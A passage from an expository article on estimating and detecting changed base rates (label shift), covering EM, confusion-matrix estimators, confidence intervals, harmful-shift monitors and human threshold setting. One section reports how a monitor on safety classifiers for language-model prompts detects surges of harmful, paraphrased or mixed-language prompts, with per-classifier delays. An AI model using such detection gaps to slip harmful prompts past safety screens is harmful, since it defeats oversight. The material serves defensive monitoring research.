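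They compared EM with methods based on the classifier's confusion matrix. They measured error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true ratios of each class's new base rate to its old one. The table gives median errors, multiplied by 1,000, for the largest samples. The last column is for a confusion-matrix method that limits extreme estimates, also with bias-corrected calibration.

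| Images and shift | EM, no calibration | EM, bias-corrected | Confusion matrix, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one digit raised to 90% of cases | 3.16 | 0.28 | 3.38 |
| CIFAR-10, severe shift | 7.95 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, severe shift | 1,716 | 116 | 236 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 363 | 88 | 73 |
| Retinas, healthy share from 73% to 90% | 57 | 10 | 22 |
| Retinas, healthy share from 73% to 50% | 197 | 195 | 423 |

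Calibration substantially improved EM's estimates in most of these tests, cutting the error by a factor of 36 on CIFAR-10. But it hardly helped when the share of healthy retinas fell to 50%, and on CIFAR-100 the confusion-matrix method did slightly better than EM when the shift was mild.

Better estimates usually led to better classifications. When the share of healthy retinas fell to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias-corrected calibration. On CIFAR-100 with a severe shift, the gains were 14.2 and 24.3 points. But the gain there with ordinary temperature scaling was 24.9 points, so the extra constants in bias-corrected calibration don't always improve accuracy.

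The choice of source base rate mattered most when calibration was poor. With temperature scaling on the retina data, setting the source base rate to the average prediction raised accuracy by about 2 points. Setting it to the share of true labels lowered accuracy by about 65 points in one test and 92 in the other, which left the classifier almost always wrong. With bias-corrected scaling, the two choices gave the same results, as one would expect, because the average prediction matches the true shares.

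### Priors on the base rates and updates after every case

When there are many classes or few cases, the most probable base rates can be extreme by chance. A common remedy is to put a prior on the base rates, usually a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, α, for each class. The second step of EM adds α − 1 imaginary cases of each class before calculating each class's share of the total. A doctor who expected a base rate near 2% could choose parameters of 3 for illness and 99 for health, which adds 2 imaginary ill people and 98 healthy ones. With thousands of real patients, these imaginary people would make little difference.

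Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, start with all parameters equal to 1, which adds no imaginary cases, and reset them each round in proportion to the current estimates rather than using outside knowledge. They tested the method on networks trained with some classes much rarer than others. In one setting on CIFAR-100, it reduced the divergence between estimated and true class shares from 0.109 with plain EM to 0.053, but accuracy fell slightly, from 68.5% to 68.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the divergence fell from 1.58 to 0.18 and accuracy rose from 46.0% to 52.8%. Hu and Barria don't report calibrating the networks first, and a lack of calibration may explain some of plain EM's poor results.

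They also offer an online version, which updates the estimate after each new case and doesn't need to store the earlier ones. That would suit a clinic in an epidemic, where the base rate changes from week to week. A constant in the method controls the size of each update. Lowering it makes the estimate adapt faster but can also let it drift away from the truth. On ImageNet the online version reached 52.2% accuracy, nearly as high as the full version. It needed about 1,500 to 2,000 cases to settle on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more on ImageNet, by which time the base rate in an epidemic might have changed.

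### Incremental updates

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, count the cases assigned to each class instead of averaging probabilities, so that their method depends less on calibration. They first assign the cases the classifier is most confident about to their most likely classes and count each class. They then go through the remaining cases in order of confidence. For each one, they reweight the classifier's probabilities using each class's share of the count so far, assign the case to its most likely class and add it to the count. Finally, they reweight the probabilities for all the cases using the resulting shares and count the classes again.

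With bias-corrected calibration, the method beat EM in every comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 calibration cases, its error, measured as in the 2020 experiments, was 2.07 thousandths under severe shift, compared with 3.16 for EM, and 0.33 under mild shift, compared with 1.15 for EM. On MNIST with 1,500 calibration cases and severe shift, the errors were close, at 0.28 for the method and 0.30 for EM. Without calibration, EM was sometimes better on MNIST. For classifiers with no calibration or simple calibration, Zhang and colleagues got better results by dividing by the share of true labels than by the average prediction, which casts some doubt on the advice about the source base rate.

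### What image benchmarks say about rare conditions

The incremental method fails on the three-result test. The software is most confident about low results, so the method starts with those and counts everyone who has one as healthy. This sets the estimated share of ill people to zero, so every later case gets a zero chance of illness and the final estimate is zero. Even if the method started with the right base rate, a high result would give a posterior probability of illness of 19.7%, so counting people by their likelier state would still find nobody ill. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, which is true of digit classifiers but not of many tests for rare illnesses.

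Benchmarks of this kind include rare classes. When class shares are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.1, some classes may have no test images. But most images of a 3 are easy to distinguish from other classes, so a good classifier can count them almost exactly. By contrast, of 1,000 people in the target setting, about 61 have a high result, and 49 of those are healthy. The estimate of the base rate depends on detecting the difference between these 61 high results and the 50 expected if nobody were ill.

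Chance can easily hide a difference this small. When the true rate is 2%, EM's estimate from a sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. In about one sample in five, the estimate would be below 0.9%, and the software would recommend treating nobody. With 10,000 people, that would happen in less than one sample in a hundred. Saerens and colleagues concluded that the size of the new data set mattered little, but they compared averages over ten runs. Averages can reveal bias, but they don't show how much an estimate varies from one sample to the next.

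Small departures from label shift also matter more when the condition is rare. If 6% of healthy people in the target setting had high results instead of 5%, and correspondingly fewer had low ones, EM would estimate a base rate of 3.8%, nearly double the true one, however many people it had data on. The doctor's rule would still work despite that error, but someone using the estimate to decide how many hospital beds to provide would be badly misled.

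Zhang and colleagues raise another concern about rare classes. Under severe shift, adjusting the classifier slightly raised its accuracy but substantially lowered its average recall, the share of each class that it identified correctly, averaged over classes. They conclude that current methods of adjustment don't reliably improve a classifier. But a fall in recall is not necessarily a fault. In the three-result example, the correct adjustment lowers the share of ill people treated from 90% to 60% and reduces the total loss by more than half. Rare classes often fare badly because the decision is simply the most likely class, which treats all errors as equally bad. With a threshold of 50% instead of 10%, the doctor would treat nobody in the target setting.

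### Errors in the base rate and errors in c

Because the evidence cutoff depends on both c and the base rate, doubling the estimated prior odds has the same effect on decisions as halving c/(1 − c). In the target setting, software would recommend treatment for middle and high results if it used the correct c of 10% with an estimated base rate of 9%, or the correct base rate of 2% with a c of 2%. Someone who saw only the recommendations couldn't tell which number was wrong.

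A wrong base rate makes the software's probabilities wrong, which can be discovered by following up patients. With the wrong base rate, the software reports that 10.6% of people with middle results are ill, but following up a few hundred of them would show that the figure is nearer 2.4%. If only c is wrong, the probabilities are all correct, so follow-up would not reveal the error. Someone would have to look again at the doctor's decisions or ask the doctor.

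More test results from the target setting and better calibration improve the estimate of the base rate, but not the estimate of how bad the doctor thinks a miss is. An error in the c for treatment affects only the treatment decision, whereas an error in the base rate distorts every decision that uses the posteriors, including those where mistakes have quite different consequences, such as whether to order a cheap second test.

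Errors in c and the base rate can together lead to the wrong rule even if neither would alone. Estimating c at 15% still gives the right rule if the base rate is correctly set at 2%, and estimating the base rate at 1.2% still gives the right rule if c is correct. But at a base rate of 1.2%, the posterior for a high result is 12.7%, which is below 15%, so software that made both errors would recommend treating nobody.

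## Detecting a changed base rate without labels

In the pneumonia example from Lipton and colleagues, a hospital's model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Nobody has altered the model, so the X-rays must have changed. If label shift is a sound assumption, the hospital can use the share of patients flagged to detect that the base rate has changed and to estimate the new one, even if the model makes many mistakes. Lipton and colleagues call these methods black box shift detection and black box shift estimation because they need only the model's outputs and a record of its past errors.

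### From the share of positives to the base rate

In the three-result example, count a high result as positive and any other result as negative. Under label shift, 60% of ill people and 5% of healthy people test positive in every setting, so the share of positives is

s = 0.6π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.55π.

Every base rate gives a different share. In the target setting 6.1% of people have a high result, so the base rate is

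π = (0.061 − 0.05)/(0.6 − 0.05) = 2%.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of source cases that belong to class j and get output i from the classifier. These shares form the confusion matrix, which someone has to measure on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Let qᵢ be the share of target cases that get output i, and let wⱼ be class j's new base rate divided by its old one. Then

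qᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ.

There is one equation for each output, and the unknowns are the ratios wⱼ. In the example the equations are

0.061 = 0.12 × w(ill) + 0.04 × w(healthy)

0.939 = 0.08 × w(ill) + 0.76 × w(healthy).

The solution is w(ill) = 0.1 and w(healthy) = 1.225. Multiplying these ratios by the old base rates of 20% and 80% gives 2% and 98%.

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is label shift, which ensures that the classifier's outputs for each class have the same distribution as before, since they depend only on the evidence. The second is that every class in the target setting also occurs in the source setting, because otherwise there is no record of the classifier's outputs for that class. The third is that the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of outputs is a weighted combination of the others'. With two classes and two outputs, this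 only requires the test to flag ill and healthy people at different rates.

Under these assumptions, the output frequencies change if and only if the base rates do. If the base rates stay the same, every wⱼ is 1 and the equations give the old frequencies. If the frequencies stay the same, setting every wⱼ to 1 solves the equations. This is the only solution because the matrix is invertible, so the base rates have not changed.

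The third assumption can fail when a condition is rare. Suppose software is trained where 2% of people are ill, and it reports only whether each person is more likely ill or healthy. Even a high result means a 19.7% chance of illness, so the software calls everyone healthy, even after the base rate changes. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the average predicted probability instead, or merging classes that the classifier can't tell apart.

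Unlike EM, the method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. When the software doubles the odds of illness it reports, EM wrongly estimates a rate of 17.5% in the target setting. But the software still gives its highest probability to the same people, so counting them still gives 2%. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

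### How accurate the estimate is

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one part of the bound is inversely proportional to the number of labelled source cases, and the other to the number of unlabelled target cases. The bound is larger when the settings differ more and when the classifier often confuses the classes.

The estimated base rate is less precise when ill and healthy people get the counted result at similar rates. In the example, an error in the share of high results leads to an error in the base rate 1/0.55, or 1.8, times as large. For middle results, which 30% of ill people and 25% of healthy people get, the multiplier would be 1/0.05, or 20. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the estimated base rate would be 27 percentage points using middle results, compared with 1.4 using high results.

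The bound measures confusion by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is close to zero when some classes produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier for which this value is largest, since it can be calculated from source data alone. This is only a rule of thumb, and in the example it leads to the less precise choice. The value is 0.156 when middle and high results are counted together and 0.115 when only high results are counted. But with 1,000 patients in the target setting, the combined count has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for high results alone.

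They also advise collecting equal numbers of cases from each class if one can choose which cases to label but knows nothing about the future base rate. This makes the software's original probabilities wrong for ordinary use but keeps the later correction accurate.

### Detecting a change and measuring it

To detect a change, we can test whether the outputs in the two settings could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose we have 100 results from each setting, and the shares of high results are exactly as expected, 16% and 6.1%. The pooled share is 11.05%, and the usual statistic for comparing two proportions is

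z = (0.16 − 0.061)/√[0.1105 × 0.8895 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 2.2.

This exceeds 1.96, the conventional cutoff for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Samples vary, so the test would detect a change this large about six times in ten. With 200 results from each setting, it would detect one nearly nine times in ten.

With more classes, the same approach compares the whole distribution of the classifier's outputs. Lipton and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits by varying how many of the fives they removed from the source data. The test raised false alarms at the intended rate when they removed none, and when they removed half, it detected the change more often than a standard test that compared the images themselves. Such comparisons get much harder as the number of dimensions grows, and images have hundreds. Training the classifier for longer made the test more sensitive.

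Measuring the new base rate takes many more cases than detecting that it has changed. With 100 patients from the target setting, the estimate of 2% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from 0 to about 10.5%. The doctor, whose c is 0.1, should treat middle results only if the base rate is above 8.5%, and high results only if it is above 0.9%. The interval contains both break-even rates, so 100 patients can be enough to detect that the illness has become rarer but too few to determine whom to treat.

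With 1,000 patients, the standard error is

√(0.061 × 0.939/1,000)/0.55 = 1.4 points,

and the interval runs from 0 to 4.7%. All of it is below 8.5%, so the doctor can stop treating middle results, and it doesn't matter for that decision whether the base rate is 1% or 4%. Even with 400 patients, the whole interval would fall below 8.5% about four times in five. With 1,000 it still includes 0.9%, so the doctor can't yet be sure that high results justify treatment. To settle that four times in five would take about 12,500 patients. Meanwhile the doctor should probably go on treating high results. If nobody is ill, this adds 0.005 to the loss per case, whereas treating nobody when the base rate is 4.7% adds 0.021.

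A change can also be easy to detect without affecting any decision. If the base rate falls from 20% to 10%, and we have 1,000 results from each setting, the test statistic is about 3.6, but the doctor should still treat middle and high results. Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting a classifier only when a shift has probably occurred, because an unnecessary correction can make it worse. When the decision maker's c is known, it is more useful to check whether the interval for the base rate contains a break-even rate.

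### When the test's accuracy is also uncertain

These intervals assume that we know exactly how often ill and healthy people get high results. Suppose we estimated those rates from 1,000 labelled people in the source setting, of whom 800 were healthy. The 5% rate among healthy people has a standard error of 0.8 points. This adds about as much uncertainty to the base rate estimate as the sample of 1,000 new patients does, raising the total standard error from 1.4 to 1.9 points. Testing more new patients can't bring the total below about 1.4 points unless we also label more source cases.

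Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, give intervals that allow for both kinds of uncertainty and are valid for samples of any size. They put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and around each output frequency in the target setting. Their confidence region contains every set of non-negative ratios that is compatible with all these intervals. If underlining marks the lower end of an interval and overlining the upper end, the conditions for each output i are

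Σⱼ C̅ᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ q̲ᵢ and Σⱼ C̲ᵢⱼwⱼ ≤ q̅ᵢ.

These conditions are linear, so a computer can quickly find the smallest and largest possible ratio for each class by linear programming.

An earlier method solved the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. It could use the upper end of an interval in one step and the lower end of the same interval in another, although no single confusion matrix can have both values. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than the earlier method's. In simulations, the earlier method's intervals were typically about 1.2 times as wide as theirs with two classes, and nearly 2,000 times as wide with 200 or more.

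The guarantee makes the interval wider. In the three-result example, with 1,000 labelled source cases and 1,000 new patients, Li and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of 0 to about 12% for the base rate, compared with 0 to 5.8% from the ordinary approximation. The wider interval includes 8.5%, so a doctor who insisted on the guarantee would need more data before changing the rule for middle results. The interval is wide partly because the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among six separate intervals.

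### False readings

The estimate can be badly wrong if label shift doesn't hold. Suppose the base rate in the target setting is 2%, but 10% of healthy people now have high results instead of 5%, and correspondingly fewer have low ones. Perhaps another infection is going round that triggers the same antibodies. The share of high results is then 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11%, and the estimated base rate is

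(0.11 − 0.05)/0.55 = 10.9%.

This is above the break-even rate of 8.5%, so the software would go back to treating middle results. Its loss per case would be 0.036, compared with 0.017 for treating only high results. More data would make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval would run from 9.8% to 12%, entirely above the break-even rate.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with five classes. They used their confidence regions to produce lists of labels that should contain the true one at least 90% of the time. When they broke the label shift assumption by making the evidence within each class more variable, lists based on the true ratios contained the right label only 87% of the time. Lists based on their regions reached 91% with 50 cases, because the regions were wide enough to make up for the error. With 100,000 cases the regions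 were narrower, and the figure fell to 87.5%.

A change in how often healthy people get high results can also hide a shift in the base rate. If the base rate falls to 2% while the share of healthy people with high results rises to 15.1%, high results still make up 16% of the total, as in the source setting. A monitor that counts only high results would therefore detect neither change.

When a test has more possible results than there are classes, we can partly check the label shift assumption. If it holds, the frequencies of the three results must be a mixture of two known patterns: 10%, 30% and 60% for ill people, and 70%, 25% and 5% for healthy people. The share of low results therefore gives a second estimate of the base rate, (0.7 − share of low results)/0.6, which should agree with the estimate from high results.

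| Change among healthy people | Low | Middle | High | Base rate from high results | Base rate from low results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 25.1% | 6.1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% move from middle to high | 68.8% | 20.2% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 2% |
| 5% move from low to high | 63.9% | 25.1% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% |

If the extra high results come from people who would otherwise have had middle ones, the two estimates disagree, and a standard goodness-of-fit test would detect the problem about four times out of five with roughly 540 patients. If they come from people who would have had low results, the estimates nearly agree, because the changed results look much like those of a population with more illness. The test would then need almost 80,000 patients to detect the problem as often. When the nurse sends some patients straight to hospital, the results fit a base rate of 2% perfectly,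 although the true rate is 12.7%, so the test would never detect that change.

With only two outputs there is no such check, because any share of positives between 5% and 60% fits some base rate exactly. A share outside that range would be a warning that the label shift assumption may not hold. When no non-negative ratios fit the data, Li and colleagues set the affected class's ratio to zero, but it may be wiser to treat this as evidence that the assumption has failed.

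Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check for complicated evidence such as images. They weight each source case by the estimated ratio for its class. If label shift holds, the weighted source cases should resemble the target cases, apart from sampling error. A large difference is evidence against label shift, but a small difference doesn't prove that it holds.

### Monitoring for harm

A clinic in an epidemic needs to check for changes repeatedly. Lipton and colleagues note that looking further back gives more data but a less current estimate. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recalculated a conventional test as new data arrived, and its error rate soon exceeded the permitted 10%. Dividing that 10% among all the checks prevents this but makes the test much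 less sensitive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, which are bounds that have a chosen probability of holding at every moment simultaneously. They argue that an alarm should sound only if a shift does harm. Their method calculates an upper bound on a model's average loss in the source setting and continually updates a lower bound on its average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, whatever kind of shift occurs, but the method needs true labels for at least some of the new cases.

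In their simulations, the effect of a changed base rate depended on how much the classes overlapped and which class became more common. When two classes were far apart, a model still separated them well after one class's share fell from 70% to 30%. When the classes overlapped, the error rate rose if the class that was rarer in training became more common, and fell if it became even rarer. In one such case, that class began at 25%, and its share had to reach about 44% before the error rate rose by 5 percentage points, the tolerance they had set.

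This definition of harm can miss the problem that matters to the doctor. The rule of treating middle and high results has a loss per case of 0.03 + 0.06π, so when the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, its loss falls from 0.042 to 0.031. The monitor would not raise an alarm, even though the rule's loss is now 2.6 times that of the best rule. One solution is to monitor the difference in loss between the old rule and treating only high results. The two rules differ only for people with middle results, so the doctor need only follow up some of those people and check whether fewer than 10% are ill.

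### Doing without most of the labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts where the deployed model will make large errors. They count how many new cases this second model flags and raise an alarm when the count rises too far. To control false alarms, they have to assume that cases wrongly flagged as large errors don't become more common after deployment. They acknowledge this may not hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic tests.

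Researchers trained models on US census data to predict whether people in one state earned more than $50,000, then applied the models to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts, and 19% of the alarms were false.

A change in the base rate is a hard case for this approach because it changes how often the same evidence leads to an error. In the three-result example, a second model trained in the source setting would flag middle results, since most people the doctor treats after a middle result are healthy. In the target setting, the share of middle results falls slightly, from 26% to 25.1%, while the share of wrong decisions rises from 26% to 29.6%, so the number of flags would not reveal the extra errors.

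A compromise is to combine a few true labels with many guessed ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the labels of new cases, then uses the true labels to estimate and remove the bias in those guesses. This controls false alarms however bad the guesses are, and better guesses lead to earlier alarms.

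The new method raised alarms only modestly earlier in the experiments, which supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. In another, with increasingly noisy images, the new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labelled-only monitor at about step 800, while a method that used no labels raised none.

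Sometimes a system can learn the correct label only for cases it doesn't decide itself, such as those it refers to a human expert. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, prove that referring a small random share of cases is enough to keep lists of plausible labels reliable on average, however the data change. The share falls as the number of cases grows, from 10% for 1,000 cases to 1% for a million, and the possible shortfall in reliability shrinks at the same rate.

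### A test on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested label-free monitoring on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. The harmful prompts came from five collections, including paraphrases and mixtures of languages. The monitor compared the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold from 50 streams without a shift, then ran 20 random repetitions of each combination of classifier, collection and window size, for a total of 800 tests.

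The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams with a shift. Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections and excluded the rest because the monitor had also raised an alarm before the shift or on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of 40 prompts after the shift. The delay varied with the classifier and the kind of prompt. For paraphrased prompts, it was 28 prompts for DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 for the larger ShieldGemma. False alarm rates on streams of 500 harmless prompts ranged from 2% to 9.5%.

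These changes were very large, with the share of harmful prompts rising from zero to nearly 100%. Leong also simulated smaller changes for DeBERTa. The monitor detected a shift at least 80% of the time only if harmful prompts made up 20% or more of the new stream. A cumulative sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts.

Shifts were hard to correct even after they were detected. After an alarm, Leong's system was designed to give more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones, a correction meant for covariate shift. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights distinguished old from new prompts perfectly, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight and the correction had almost no effect. The correction also suited this change poorly, because the old cases were all harmless and the new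 ones were all labelled harmful.

Changes among harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a mixture of ordinary requests, including creative writing, code and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because these harmless prompts produced different scores. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. Two runs of the cumulative sum test on mixed prompts gave conflicting false alarm rates of about 7% and 100%, and Leong makes no claim about the test's reliability on such prompts.

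## How people adjust their thresholds to base rates

Observers who infer people's values from their decisions usually assume that people raise their evidence cutoff when a condition becomes rarer, as the formula requires. Psychologists have tested this by varying how common each kind of case is and how much each correct answer earns. Most people in these experiments move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern called conservatism. In some tasks people don't move it at all, and in others they move it the wrong way.

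### Unequal base rates and unequal payoffs

Locke and colleagues varied both base rates and payoffs in one experiment. Ten people, three of whom co-wrote the paper, saw a striped patch for 70 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. The researchers set the tilt so that an unbiased person would be right about 69% of the time. In each of seven 700-trial sessions, 25%, 50% or 75% of the patches tilted right. A correct answer earned either 3 points for both directions, or 4 points for one direction and 2 for the other. Participants knew these figures before each session and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

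Eight of the ten participants moved their cutoffs too little for both base rates and payoffs. Five of those eight fell significantly further short for payoffs than for base rates, and one showed the reverse, but the average difference across the group was not significant. Most earlier studies had found a clearer difference. In a 2002 review, Maddox concluded that people's cutoffs are nearly optimal when base rates are unequal but not when payoffs are, even if the best cutoff is the same in both cases.

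Maddox and Bohil suggested that people want to be right as well as to earn points. When only the base rates are unequal, the same cutoff maximizes both accuracy and points, but when payoffs are unequal, people have to make more mistakes to earn the most points. In the tilt task with equal base rates and payoffs of 4 and 2, the cutoff that earns the most points lowers accuracy from 69% to about 65%.

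Another explanation is that people have little to gain from moving further. In the same example, the best cutoff raises average earnings only from 2.07 to 2.19 points per trial, and someone who moves halfway to it gets about three quarters of the increase. With equal payoffs and a base rate of 75%, the best cutoff would raise earnings from 2.07 to 2.33 points, so people have more reason to move.

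Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, found evidence for this second explanation. Their participants said which of two places on a screen contained a faint pattern, while the probability of each place and the reward for each correct answer varied. Participants also chose between gambles, which measured how each person weighed money and probabilities. Their cutoffs were far from optimal even by their own distorted weights. How steeply a person's subjective gain rose as the cutoff began to move away from neutral was a better predictor of where they set it.

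If people respond too weakly to costs, their cutoffs suggest that they consider the two errors more equally bad than they really do. Suppose the doctor in the three-result example, who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, allows fully for the base rate but adjusts the logarithm of the cutoff only half as far as they should for the costs. The doctor then acts as if a miss were only three times as bad. At a base rate of 20%, the cutoff on the likelihood ratio is (1/3) × 4 = 1.33, which is above the middle result's 1.2, so the doctor treats only high results. An observer who assumes that the doctor is optimal will conclude that c is above 23.1%, although it is actually 10%.

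A doctor who adjusts fully for the costs but only half as much as they should for the base rate causes a different mistake. This doctor treats the right patients where the base rate is 20%, but still treats patients with middle results where it is 2%. From the decisions at 2%, the observer will conclude that the doctor considers a miss at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor's values will seem to have changed between the two clinics. If the doctor adjusts half as much as they should for both the costs and the base rate, the errors offset each other, and with only three possible results the doctor makes the right decisions in both clinics.

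The problem may be smaller for real doctors than these experiments suggest. Participants had to adopt payoffs that someone else had chosen, worth a few dollars at most, whereas doctors have their own fear of missing an illness. The tilt task does not show whether people also respond too weakly to values they already hold.

Locke and colleagues found two further departures from the theory. When base rates and payoffs are both unequal, the adjustments for each should add up on a logarithmic scale, but for four of the ten participants they did not. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which should depend on the base rate but not on the payoffs. No participant's ratings followed this pattern. Some ignored both base rates and payoffs, while others were more confident in whichever answer paid more. Asking people how sure they are may therefore not reveal their beliefs separately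 from their values.

### Base-rate neglect and learning from experience

People often use a base rate less well when they read about it than when they experience it. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by its evidence while giving too little weight to how common the condition is. In a population where 2% of people are ill, a high result with a likelihood ratio of 12 means a 19.7% chance of illness. Someone who ignored the base rate entirely would take it to mean a 92% chance.

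According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, participants in many studies make some, but only limited, use of base rates they read in a written summary. Several other studies found that people are sensitive to base rates they learn by encountering cases themselves. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction between reasoning problems, where neglect of base rates is common, and perceptual tasks, where it is not.

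People who read that 2% of patients are ill still have to combine that number with the evidence, which means doing Bayes' rule in their heads. People who decide one case after another and learn the outcomes can find a good cutoff without knowing the base rate at all. One of the models that Norton and colleagues tested works like this. It leaves the cutoff alone after a correct answer, and after an error moves it a little towards the case that the person misjudged. When a condition becomes rarer, more of the errors are false alarms, so the cutoff rises. (Other models fitted their participants better.)

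Learning from experience works less well for rare conditions. At a base rate of 2%, a doctor who sees 50 patients has a 36% chance of seeing nobody with the condition. Doctors also may never find out what happened to the patients they sent home, so they learn less from their misses than from their false alarms.

### Following a change

Norton and colleagues studied how quickly people respond when a base rate changes without warning. Eleven participants used an ellipse's orientation to judge which of two categories it belonged to, and learned the right answer after each trial. Every 80 to 120 trials, the share of ellipses from one category jumped to a new value between 20% and 80%. In one version of the task, participants marked their cutoff with a line before each ellipse appeared, so the researchers could track how it changed.

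All of the participants adjusted their cutoffs to the base rate, but they responded too quickly to recent cases. In the simplest model that fitted well, participants estimate the base rate from a running average in which a case loses nearly two thirds of its influence within about four to seven trials. Because the average rests on so few cases, participants kept moving their cutoffs even while the base rate stayed the same, which would look like random inconsistency to an observer.

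The model also mixes the running average with a fixed guess of 50%. The weight on the average was 0.58 in the ordinary version of the task and 0.74 in the version with the line. When 80% of ellipses came from one category, participants therefore acted as if the share were typically 67% in the ordinary version and 72% in the version with the line. A more complicated model, in which people reason about when the base rate last changed but hold mistaken beliefs about how such changes happen, fitted equally well.

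At a base rate of 2%, a doctor who used the same weights would act as if the rate were between 14% and 22%, and would keep treating patients with middle results. A 2% rate is well outside the range that Norton and colleagues tested, but the example shows how a pull towards even odds matters most for rare conditions.

People can also learn base rates without being told the right answers. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) had participants judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, in blocks of 15 to 42 trials in which one direction could be more common. Participants received no feedback, so they had to learn from their own decisions. The researchers propose that people consider how confident they would have been in each decision if both directions had been equally likely. If people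 used their actual confidence instead, they would be treating their existing expectation as new evidence for itself.

### Setting the threshold of an alarm

Some people choose a cutoff explicitly, as when they adjust a smoke alarm or an intensive care monitor. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students run a simulated production line on which an automatic signal marked each product as faulty or intact. The students set the signal's threshold for each batch and could change it after every ten products. They knew the payoffs and the share of faulty products.

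One third of the students had no other information. Another third also saw how often the signal would mark faulty and intact products as faulty, and the rest saw how likely a product was to be faulty given each signal. No group set optimal thresholds, but the last group came closest. That makes sense because those figures are posteriors, which already take the base rate into account.

Botzer and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which people moved an adjustable threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. They still performed almost as well as people for whom a computer set the optimal threshold. Someone can therefore perform well while making adjustments that would badly mislead an observer trying to infer what that person cares about.

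### The low-prevalence effect

People who search images for something rare often miss it. In a simulated baggage-screening task that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters because real screening is mostly a search for rare things. In North America, mammograms reveal only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experiments have also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

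Missing more targets when they are rare can be correct, because the cutoff given by the formula also rises. Consider a searcher who, when half the images have a target, misses 7% of targets and wrongly reports one in 7% of the other images. In the standard model, where the evidence from each kind of image follows a bell curve of the same width, this searcher treats the two errors as equally bad. If only 1% of images had a target, a searcher who still weighed the errors equally should miss about 53% of targets. One who missed 30% would have raised the cutoff too little, and would seem to consider a miss about six times as bad as a false alarm.

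Whether a 30% miss rate is too high therefore depends on how much worse a missed weapon actually is than a needless search. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cutoff at 1% prevalence is the one this searcher used at 50%, and the miss rate should have stayed at 7%.

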